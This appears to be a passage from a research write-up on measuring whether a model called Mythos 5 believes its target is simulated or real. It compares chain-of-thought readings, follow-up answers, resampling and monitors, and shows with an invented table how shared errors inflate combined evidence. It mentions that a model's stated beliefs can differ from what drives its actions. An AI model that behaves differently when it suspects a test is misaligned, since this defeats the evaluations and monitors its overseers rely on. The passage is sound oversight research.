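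A single ranking of the methods is probably a mistake, because they measure different things. The chain of thought is the best record of which situation a model names, while resampling is the best test of which situation drives its actions. Mythos 5 showed that these can be different situations. Before treating two readings as contradictory, a researcher should check that they measure the same thing. For example, a model can write that the target is simulated and also act the same whether or not the target looks real.

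### Adding up readings that disagree

When two readings measure the same thing, Bayes' rule combines them by multiplying their likelihood ratios. Multiplying them is correct only if the methods' errors are independent, meaning that when one method is wrong, the other is no more likely than usual to be wrong.

In the invented example below, a researcher has 100 runs in which a model believes its target is simulated and 100 in which it believes the target is real. The researcher checks how often the model describes the target as simulated in its chain of thought and in its answer to a follow-up question.

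| Reading | Runs where it infers "simulated" | Runs where it infers "real" | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought says "simulated" | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Answer says "simulated" | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Both, if errors are independent | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| Both, if errors are mostly shared | 64 | 16 | 4 |

If the two readings' errors are independent, both are wrong in only 4 of the 100 "real" runs, so agreement between them is strong evidence. But a model that has reasoned its way to a false conclusion will repeat it when asked, which makes both readings wrong. If both are wrong in 16 runs, their agreement is no stronger evidence than either reading alone, and multiplying their likelihood ratios of 4 counts the same evidence twice.

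Double counting can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a third method, with errors unrelated to the other two, gives a reading that is five times as likely if the model inferred "real" as if it inferred "simulated". From even odds, the researcher who multiplied the first two likelihood ratios now gets 16 to 5 for "simulated", or 76%, while the researcher who allowed for the shared error gets 4 to 5, or 44%.

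Many of the readings on Mythos 5 probably share errors in this way. The chain of thought and the follow-up answers are both the model's account of itself, and a monitor that reads the chain of thought inherits its mistakes. On the other side, the fresh copies and the autoencoder both assess fragments without the history of the run, so both may classify a good imitation as real. The template lens and the autoencoder read the same model's activations. Even the agreement between Anthropic and the UK institute is weaker evidence than two separate confirmations, since they studied the same model with similar designs and discussed their findings with each other.

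Researchers can measure the overlap if they have cases with known answers, such as models trained to mark the situation they have inferred. They would run both methods on the same prompts and count how often each is wrong and how often both are. Without those counts, a cautious approach is to group the readings that share a source, calculate with only the strongest from each group, and then repeat the calculation treating all the readings as independent. If the two results fall on opposite sides of 50%, as 44% and 76% do, the readings have not settled the question. Asking the model another question probably won't settle it either, but editing the evidence might.
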